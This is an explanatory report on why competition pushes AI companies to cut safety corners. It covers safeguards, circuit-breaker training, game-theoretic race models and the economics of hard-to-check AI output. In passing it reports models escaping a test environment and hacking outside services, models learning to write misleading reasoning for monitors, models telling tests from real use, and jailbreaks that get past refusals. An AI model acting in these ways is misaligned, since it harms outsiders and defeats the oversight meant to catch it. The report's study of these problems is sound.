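# Collective action problems and the limits of technical safeguards in AI deployment

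## What are technical safeguards, circuit breakers and collective action problems?

Technical safeguards are measures that companies build into or around an AI system to prevent or limit harm. Testing takes time, and the same companies compete to release their systems quickly. Suppose one company wants six more weeks to test an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, while its rival could release a similar agent tomorrow. Customers can compare the two agents on price and speed, but they cannot tell which is more likely to delete the wrong files or enter a network without authorization. The company that waits may lose those customers and get no credit for the extra testing. If both companies would rather test for longer, but both release early because each expects the other to, they have a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for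 itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced something like this choice in September 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, wrote that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. Customers could not tell how far short the model fell.

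Competition continued despite Astra's delay. Huxiu's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026), a round-up from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI soon released a cheaper model that came close to Astra on core agent tasks at a fifth of the price, and Anthropic countered with a model that was 30% faster and 30% cheaper. Buyers can check numbers like these, but they would have found it much harder to check whether Astra stayed within what users had authorised and told them plainly what it had done, which were the concerns that held it back. The delay may still have been good business. Huxiu reports that some bank analysts thought so because OpenAI has to keep its large corporate and government customers.

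### The main safeguards

Both the developer, which builds an AI model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or an organisation, can add safeguards. Developers use refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Users still get round it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on more than 100 experts. Filters work outside the model and block harmful material entering or leaving it. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

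Monitors check user requests, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or its internal activity for signs of trouble. But if a developer trains a model until its written reasoning looks harmless, the model can learn to write misleading reasoning.

Permission limits restrict what an agent can access. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. TechSpot reports that the conditions for restarting much of that research included sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), network isolation, fewer privileges and security logging. Limits like these make agents less useful. For example, an agent that cannot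 reach the internet cannot book a flight.

Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the system takes it. But people tend to trust the system more than they should, and nobody could approve every reply in a chat service with millions of users. Staged release opens a system to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported one example from September 2026. A company can also stage use by its own staff. In November 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its controls.

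Developers often layer these measures so that one catches what another misses, but Bengio and colleagues find no combination that is perfectly reliable. They add that the existence of an effective safeguard does not make anyone safe, because developers differ in what they adopt and how well they apply it. This point bears directly on competition.

### Three meanings of "circuit breaker"

A household circuit breaker cuts the current when it rises above a set level. Writers on AI have borrowed the term for a training method, an automatic halt, and a company's promise to stop.

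The circuit-breaker training method comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. A model trained to refuse can still produce harmful text if a user gets past the refusal, so Zou and colleagues changed the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes before producing each word. They collected a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations, and added examples of refusals to the second set if the model had already been trained to refuse. On the harmful set, they trained the model until its representations were at right angles to the original model's (a cosine similarity of zero). On the ordinary set, they penalised any change from the original representations. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer but cannot complete it.

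They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Its score on a standard test of conversation barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. This was a striking result for 2024, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described modern AI systems as persistently vulnerable to such attacks.

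An automatic halt stops a running system or a whole market, as when a stock exchange suspends trading because prices have fallen too fast. A deployer can connect a monitor to a shutdown switch so that an agent stops when it starts to behave abnormally, without anyone having to decide. The main reason to automate the halt is speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point to flash crashes, in which trading algorithms move prices faster than people can respond. However, someone has to choose in advance a condition that a machine can measure, such as the agent contacting an outside server, which rules out conditions such as the agent giving bad advice.

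A company's promise to stop at a stated danger level is a safety commitment. Unlike a circuit breaker, it doesn't take effect automatically. The company's own staff measure the danger, judge whether the model has reached that level, and choose what to stop and for how long. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for temporarily slowing its work: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

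Outsiders may struggle even to establish what a developer has paused. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. Johnson described it as a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Both may be right, since Amodei wrote of more than one pause.

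### Externalities and collective action

Safeguards cost their maker money, but much of the benefit goes to other people. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not make the decision. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Hugging Face was in much the same position as those pedestrians and drivers when OpenAI's test went wrong. We should expect companies to spend too little on preventing harms they do not pay for.

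A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. Public trust in AI is similar in some ways, because careless companies benefit from the trust that careful ones build. Taking a benefit like this without helping to provide it is called free riding. Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters a market late can also free-ride on the front-runner's research and development, which is one reason being first is not always an advantage.

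When Askell and colleagues speak of companies "cooperating", they mean only that each maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. The companies can still compete over everything else. Not every collective action problem is bad for the public. A price war hurts the companies but benefits their customers, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. A race to release poorly tested systems, however, harms the public as well as the companies.

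Economists use two simple games to describe how a collective action problem can arise, and each requires a different solution. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by cutting corners on safety whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. A sincere promise from the rival does not help, because each company would still gain by cutting corners. The rewards have to change, for example through fines, lawsuits or customers who will pay more for safety.

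In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each company prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too, and cuts corners only for fear that the other will. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Good evidence that a rival is testing properly may be enough to keep a company careful. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa. They also note that a prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt when the same companies interact repeatedly, because each can reward good faith and punish betrayal.

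It is not obvious which game AI companies are playing, and their leaders' statements are weak evidence. The leaders tend to talk as if it were an assurance game. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as an example for others to follow but, in Johnson's account, suggested that the company would not hold back alone while competitors passed it. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same things, in the hope that its rivals would slow down first.

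Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the research on collective action in AI. De Neufville's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* groups the proposed solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the AI community.

### Results that are hard to check

How much a company gains from being careful depends on whether others can tell that it is. Some AI results are easy to check even when they are very hard to produce. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, anyone can run a program that checks every step and get the same result, without having to trust the AI or the company that made it.

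Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system whether to build a factory abroad. The results will take years to appear, and exchange rates, competitors and the factory's managers will also affect them. Nobody can repeat those years with different advice to compare the results. The manufacturer may also have asked because it lacked the expertise to judge the answer itself.

A hard-to-verify setting is a use of AI in which checking whether the output is right or safe is slow, costly or impossible for the person relying on it. The delay need not be long. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of internal bleeding. A layperson cannot assess an AI system's answer, and even an experienced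 doctor would need time and close attention to do so. Unverified deployment means using such an answer without a check good enough to catch serious errors. This can result from carelessness or from the lack of an adequate check that the user can afford.

The safety of an AI product is hard to verify. Askell and colleagues compare it with aviation software, which the people who depend on it cannot evaluate directly. Developers know more than their customers, but they also have trouble verifying safety. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

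### Accidents, misuse and system-wide harm

A company's incentive to prevent harm depends a good deal on who suffers it. In the simplest kind of accident, the company's product fails its own users, as when an agent deletes a customer's files or a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. Users who notice the error know whom to blame, and they can complain, leave or sue. This gives the company a selfish reason to prevent such accidents, at least where users would notice the error.

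Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as writing malicious software or making sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim often has no connection to the AI company, while the culprit may be a paying customer. Companies use refusal training, filters and user monitoring largely to counter misuse.

System-wide harm comes from many AI systems interacting, and it can happen while each of them does what its owner intended. A flash crash is an example. Shared components add to the danger: a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single flaw can surface in all of them at once, as Bengio and colleagues warn. (Their own category of "systemic risks" is broader and takes in effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Askell and colleagues use "structural risks" in a similarly broad way.)

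Incidents do not always fit these categories neatly. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face by accident, in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but the victims were outsiders. When harm is system-wide, it may be impossible to say who is at fault. A company's monitors cover only its own systems, so no single developer is well placed to notice such harm building up.

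## Why can competition make every company less careful than it wants to be?

A company can see a danger and still cut corners because of what it expects its rivals to do. Whether it does depends partly on how much an accident would harm it. The numbers in the following two-company game are illustrative.

Suppose two companies sell AI agents. If they release at the same speed, each earns 5. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast company earns 8 and the careful one 2. An accident costs each company an amount C, whichever caused it, because customers lose trust in both. The chance of an accident is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 15% if both are fast. A company's expected payoff is its earnings minus C times the chance of an accident. If both are fast and C is 20, each can expect 5 − 0.15 × 20 = 2.

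| Cost of an accident (C) | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| 70 | 5 | 1 | −5 | −5.5 |

When an accident costs 20, each company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both companies are therefore fast and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When an accident costs 40, each company does best by matching its rival, which makes this an assurance game. At 70, being careful is best even against a fast rival, and the collective action problem disappears.

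A company does better by being careful once C passes 30 if its rival is careful, but only once C passes 60 if its rival is fast. The second threshold is higher because being careful removes the whole 10% risk when the rival is careful, but only lowers the risk from 15% to 10% when the rival is fast.

C covers only what the companies lose. If the accident also cost the public 1,000, every number in the table would stay the same.

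People who disagree about whether AI companies or countries face a prisoner's dilemma are often disagreeing about the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, is not a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing adds so much risk, and winning may be worth so much less than advocates of racing suppose, that racing is not in the racer's own interest. In the game's terms, C is larger than those advocates think and the 8 may be smaller.

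### Why markets usually produce safe goods

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not release untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers who know a product is dangerous pay less for it or refuse to buy it. A bad accident damages the maker's reputation and may lead to lawsuits, and regulators can impose fines or stricter rules. These pressures limit how much companies reduce safety, though they do not stop companies from racing.

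Askell and colleagues expect all of these pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because its safety is hard to verify and many of its victims are not customers. For example, when a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An overconfident company may also neglect a risk without deciding to.

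Liability is limited to what a company and its insurers can pay, so a disaster that does ten times that much damage costs the company no more than one that just bankrupts it. Regulation requires officials who understand the technology in detail, and companies can move to another country to avoid it. Finally, if AI advances in sudden leaps, the winner could gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts can react. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, when there was little regulation aimed at AI, so their account of the law is dated, but their points about outside victims and companies' limited ability to pay still apply.

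They then ask what would make a company choose care when it is unsure what its rival will do. Let p be the chance it gives to the rival's being careful. In the game with C at 40, being careful is worth 5p − 2(1 − p) and being fast is worth 4p − (1 − p), so care is the better choice only if p is more than one half. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to one part of this comparison:

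- High trust: the company thinks it more likely that the rival will be careful (p is higher).
- Shared upside: both gain more if both are careful (the 5).
- Low exposure: a careful company loses less if its rival turns out to be fast (the −2).
- Low advantage: a fast company gains less from a careful rival (the 4).
- Shared downside: it is worse for both if both are fast (the −1).

Exposure and advantage depend on how much business goes to whoever is first. If the fast company earned 6 and the careful one 4, instead of 8 and 2, there would be no prisoner's dilemma even with C at 20. A company that cut corners against a careful rival would expect 4 instead of 5, and against a fast rival it would expect 2 whether or not it cut corners. A close race strengthens the incentive to cut corners, because a small cut in safety may change who wins. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to address this in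 advance. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

Being first is not always an advantage, so Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Competition can even make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled the timing of AI releases in *AI Safety and Competition* and found that rivalry can distort it in two ways. Companies release too early when the first to release has an advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back to learn from its rivals' mistakes. If every company does this, too few enter the market.

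### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue in *Racing to the Precipice* that information about rivals can also increase the danger. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

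A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting in deciding the winner.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. It also raises the chance of disaster by ε if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is at least 1. So each team takes fewer precautions when there are more teams (higher n), when they dislike one another more (higher e), or when skill counts for less (lower μ).

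Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

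A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, because it will probably lose if it is careful. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the two best teams. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake, so a very close race is dangerous even if both teams are excellent.

The model has exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the weak teams that gamble on safety are then less likely to win.

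In this model, information about how capable the teams are is harmful, but that does not mean AI companies should keep everything secret. The teams never see one another's precautions before choosing their own, and they race only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies that can change speed or stop at any moment. In that setting, the prospect of a future race can give both a reason to go slowly now. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain because neither company can be sure that the other has not sped up.

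The same paper finds that even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI capabilities can, both companies could still end up racing at full speed.

### More companies, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, the model rests on the assumptions that a catastrophe is possible and that companies believe being first is enormously valuable.

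If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly. Competition usually has the opposite effect, with more sellers leading to better products. Dziuda told the Harris School that companies cut corners because they "try to outpace one another".

Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. A mild version of this occurs in the game above when C is 40. Two fast companies expect to lose 1 each, but either would lose 2 by being careful alone. Leaving the race would not help much either, because a catastrophe would also hit a company that had left, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

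*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which companies deploy as fast as possible while expecting to lose money. Fear of a catastrophe therefore does not always make companies careful. In the two-company game, a larger C eventually makes both companies careful because each one's speed adds to the risk. But if a company believes that its rivals will cause the catastrophe whatever it does, C is the same whether it speeds up or slows down, so a worse catastrophe gives it no extra reason to slow down.

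Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to move more slowly and safely. If the commitment is credible, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This works in an assurance game but would fail in the prisoner's dilemma with C at 20, because a rival certain of facing a careful company would still prefer the payoff of 6 from being less careful to the 5 from being careful.

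They find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, but above it they make one more likely. A plausible reason is that a company that expects to profit from AGI wants to protect that profit, so it will spend part of any new money on safety. In an industry with few companies, a cap on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

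A public AI project that put safety first could also help, partly by leading private companies to be more cautious. But it would add a competitor, and in the model, public entry helps only when the newcomer is cautious, and even then only in some circumstances. A government that founded a project to beat a rival country might well make the race worse.

As Bueno de Mesquita points out, AI companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, even while they spend billions on development. In the model, a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up.

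Companies racing to build advanced AI hurry partly because they want to win and partly because each would bear only some of the harm from an accident. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes by modelling three companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates.

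These numbers come from a scenario, not a forecast. Gan assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce this. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains only 44% of the difference. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because making each company pay for the danger it creates would address the second cause but leave the prize as tempting as before.

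Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race becomes more dangerous when companies know a rival is close behind, but in Gan's model, having the rival's findings ends the race. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, so they would get only part of this benefit.

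### Could there be a race to the top?

People more optimistic about competition speak of a "race to the top". Businesses do not want an agent that deletes their records, so the safest supplier should win them as customers, and its rivals will have to improve to keep up. This argument rejects the models' shared assumption that a company loses ground by being careful. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have speed and safety draw on the same resources.

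If the optimists are right, the two-company game gives the higher earnings to the wrong company. Suppose customers value care so much that a careful company earns 6 while its fast rival earns 4. Each company then does best by being careful, whatever its rival does, even if an accident costs the companies nothing.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this idea some formal support. In its model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can pay for further training of its own before they all compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, and accidents damage the reputation of the business that deployed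 the chatbot.

Competition makes these businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each has a reason to spend more. If they could collude, they would generally spend less. This collective action problem benefits the public, much as a price war does.

The developer, however, may spend too little on safety, because its fees do not capture all the benefit that its safety work brings to others. This weakens the case for optimism, since frontier developers are in the developer's position in this model. Tsoy assumes that accidents cause the developer no direct reputational harm, which is too pessimistic for a company that puts its name on a popular chatbot. On the other hand, the model covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic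 risks.

The race to the top is therefore most credible for frequent, visible errors that hurt paying customers. OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra included some errors of this kind. The argument is much weaker for misuse, which seldom hurts the businesses that pay for a model unless a scandal reaches them or the government steps in. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly makes the profit motive for safe AI depend on market demand or fear of costly regulation. Rare catastrophes are the hardest case, because a company can't build a reputation for avoiding something that has never happened.

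### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

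Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 over the next five years. That put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

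The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the survey. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the estimate fell from 21% to 12%. The experts may think races are easier to control than most of the other dangers. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different ones. Estimates that start high can also fall by more than those that start low.

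These figures are all opinions and do not test the economic models. Specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and the experts here rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to name the three risks that concerned them most, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. It may be harder to picture than a cyberattack, since a race causes harm mainly by making other risks on the list more likely.

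## Why is the pressure stronger where results are hard to check?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what can happen when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are "lemons", and only the sellers know which is which. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers will pay no more than the average value, $7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, which leaves only lemons, and once buyers realise this they offer at most $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though a sale at $9,000 would have benefited both buyer and seller.

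The buyer of a lemon finds out eventually, usually when the car breaks down. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out that some qualities of a product or service stay hidden even after the buyer has used it. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still does not know whether the old part was faulty. Economists call products and services like this credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust.

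Whether AI output is a credence good depends on the task and the user. Someone who reads both languages can judge a translation, but the people who most need one cannot. A contract summary may read well but omit the one clause that matters, and the user may not discover this until a dispute years later, if ever. A bad reputation, which can ruin a restaurant, is slow to form here because customers cannot complain about failures they have not noticed.

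### Competing on what buyers can see

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI companies whose customers can see price and speed but not reliability. Each company offers either an ordinary AI model or a more reliable one, which makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to develop and run. The maker of the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate of its quality, such as an independent audit, but only some customers understand it. The rest choose by price, speed and familiarity.

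Suppose the reliable model prevents errors that would cost each user 10, its slowness costs the user 3, and it costs 1 more to run. Society gains 6 for every user who has it. But if only 20% of customers understand the certificate, customers on average value the extra reliability at 2 and the lost speed at 3, so the better product looks worse to them. Its maker would have to charge less than its rival for something that costs more to run, and would earn more by selling the ordinary model. In this example, more than 40% of customers would have to understand the certificate before the reliable model earned more per sale than the ordinary one, and a larger share would be needed to cover the costs of development and certification.

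In what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, both companies sell the ordinary model, although people would be better off overall if one of them sold the reliable model. Neither company builds the reliable model because too few customers would pay for it. This differs from selling a lemon, where the seller hides a defect. More competition may not help, because the companies would compete harder over price, speed and convenience. Fluent writing can also win customers, since a confident wrong answer looks much like a confident right one.

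The model has only two companies and one round of competition. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on data, though economists have run laboratory tests of similar markets. The model assumes that customers who do not understand the certificate ignore reliability, which is too pessimistic for a large business that tries several products on its own records before buying. It also assumes, too optimistically, that every certificate is truthful.

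### When work is cheaper to do than to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of doing a task with the cost of checking it. They arrange all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). Having an AI agent do task i costs

c_A = i / K_C

where K_C stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. As K_C grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. Having a person check the result costs

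c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

- w is the wage.
- t_fb is the feedback latency, the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. It is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for an investment.
- S_nm is the checkers' stock of experience, which helps them spot a mistake without waiting for its consequences.

A company automates a task if c_A is less than w, the cost of paying a person to do it. It can afford to check the result if c_H is less than B, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones:

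| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for an agent to do | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Cheaper for a person to do | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A company that cannot afford to check its agents' work can still profit from deploying them in the runaway risk zone if it expects to bear little of the harm from a failure.

In an example with a wage of w = 1, a checking budget of B = 2, K_C = 0.8 and S_nm = 2, results take longer to judge for tasks that are harder to automate (t_fb = 10i). Automating a task costs i/0.8, which is below the wage when i is below 0.8, so agents do 80% of tasks. Checking a task costs 1 × 10i/2 = 5i, which is within the budget only when i is below 0.4, so companies can afford to check 40% of tasks. If agents divide their work evenly among the tasks they do, half of it goes unchecked.

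The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of agents' work that someone can afford to check, here 0.5. (Catalini and colleagues also use s_v for the share of all tasks that are both automated and affordable to check, which would be 0.4, but the next formula needs the share of deployed work.) They write the harm that companies do not pay for as

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

where L_a is the amount of work agents do and τ is their alignment, from 0 to 1, meaning how closely they do what people intended. If L_a is 100 and τ is 0.9, then X_A = 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5.

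The table shows what happens when computing power rises and, separately, when companies spend more on checking. Catalini and colleagues assume that agents' work (L_a) grows in proportion to computing power (K_C), so raising K_C from 0.8 to 1 raises L_a from 100 to 125.

| | Tasks automated | Tasks affordable to check | Agents' work left unchecked | Agents' work (L_a) | Harm (X_A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
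| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 50% | 100 | 5 |
| K_C raised to 1 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 125 | 7.5 |
| B raised to 3 | 80% | 60% | 25% | 100 | 2.5 |

A 25% increase in computing power increases the harm by 50%, because agents do more work and the checking budget covers none of the newly automated tasks. Raising that budget by 50% halves the harm.

A company acting alone has little reason to spend more on checking. If it checks everything, it must turn down half of the work its agents could do or charge much more for it. A rival that skips the checks can sell all of it, and the two companies' work looks the same to buyers. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a market for lemons in AI agents, with cheap, unchecked work driving out the rest. They add that companies can also free-ride on one another's checking. They call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" because the work looks good,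 as when software passes every test but contains a security flaw.

They also expect checking to become harder over time. People learn to check work by doing that work themselves, so experience will decline if agents take over the routine tasks that once trained junior staff. In the example, if S_nm fell from 2 to 1.5, companies could check only 30% of tasks, and 62.5% of agents' work would go unchecked. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training. The remaining experts face their own collective action problem, because their corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them. They might all gain by withholding this knowledge, but if one expert refuses to sell it, someone else will sell it.

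The conclusion depends heavily on the formula for c_H, which multiplies the wage by the delay before the result is known. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that an expert who approves a piece of work remains responsible for it until the result is known. But an engineer may need only a week to check the design of a bridge that will stand for 50 years. Where slow results do not make checking expensive, the runaway risk zone is smaller than the formula implies.

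The formula for harm is also crude. It treats all checked work as harmless and measures unchecked work only by quantity, so an hour spent on office party invitations counts the same as an hour spent on a dam. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate the model's quantities from data, so the example shows whether harm rises or falls when computing power or checking budgets change, but not how large the harm is.

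### When one AI checks another

A company that cannot afford human checkers can ask a second AI system to check the first. In the model, a check then costs the lesser of the human cost and ξ/K_C, where ξ is the amount of computing a check needs. If ξ is 1 in the starting example, an AI check costs 1.25 per task. That is within the budget of 2, so the company could record all its agents' work as checked, and the harm would appear to fall from 5 to zero.

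Catalini and colleagues argue that this confidence would be false, because two similar systems are likely to miss the same errors. To represent this, they multiply the rate at which agents drift from people's intentions by a "correlation penalty". They assume this penalty is much greater than 1 but do not measure it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that makes the problem easier to measure. Suppose two AI models judge the same false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

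p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated (a correlation of 0), 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first model also makes every mistake the second makes, 5% get past both. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of 15 open-weight models. If the two models' errors were correlated at that level, 2.1% of false claims would get past both. The second model would still be useful, catching 79% of the first one's errors, but a company that assumed the errors were unrelated would expect it to catch 95%.

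Choosing a checker from a different developer may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, using two methods of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates matter at least as much as their similarity, so an accurate checker from the same family may be better than a weak one from another.

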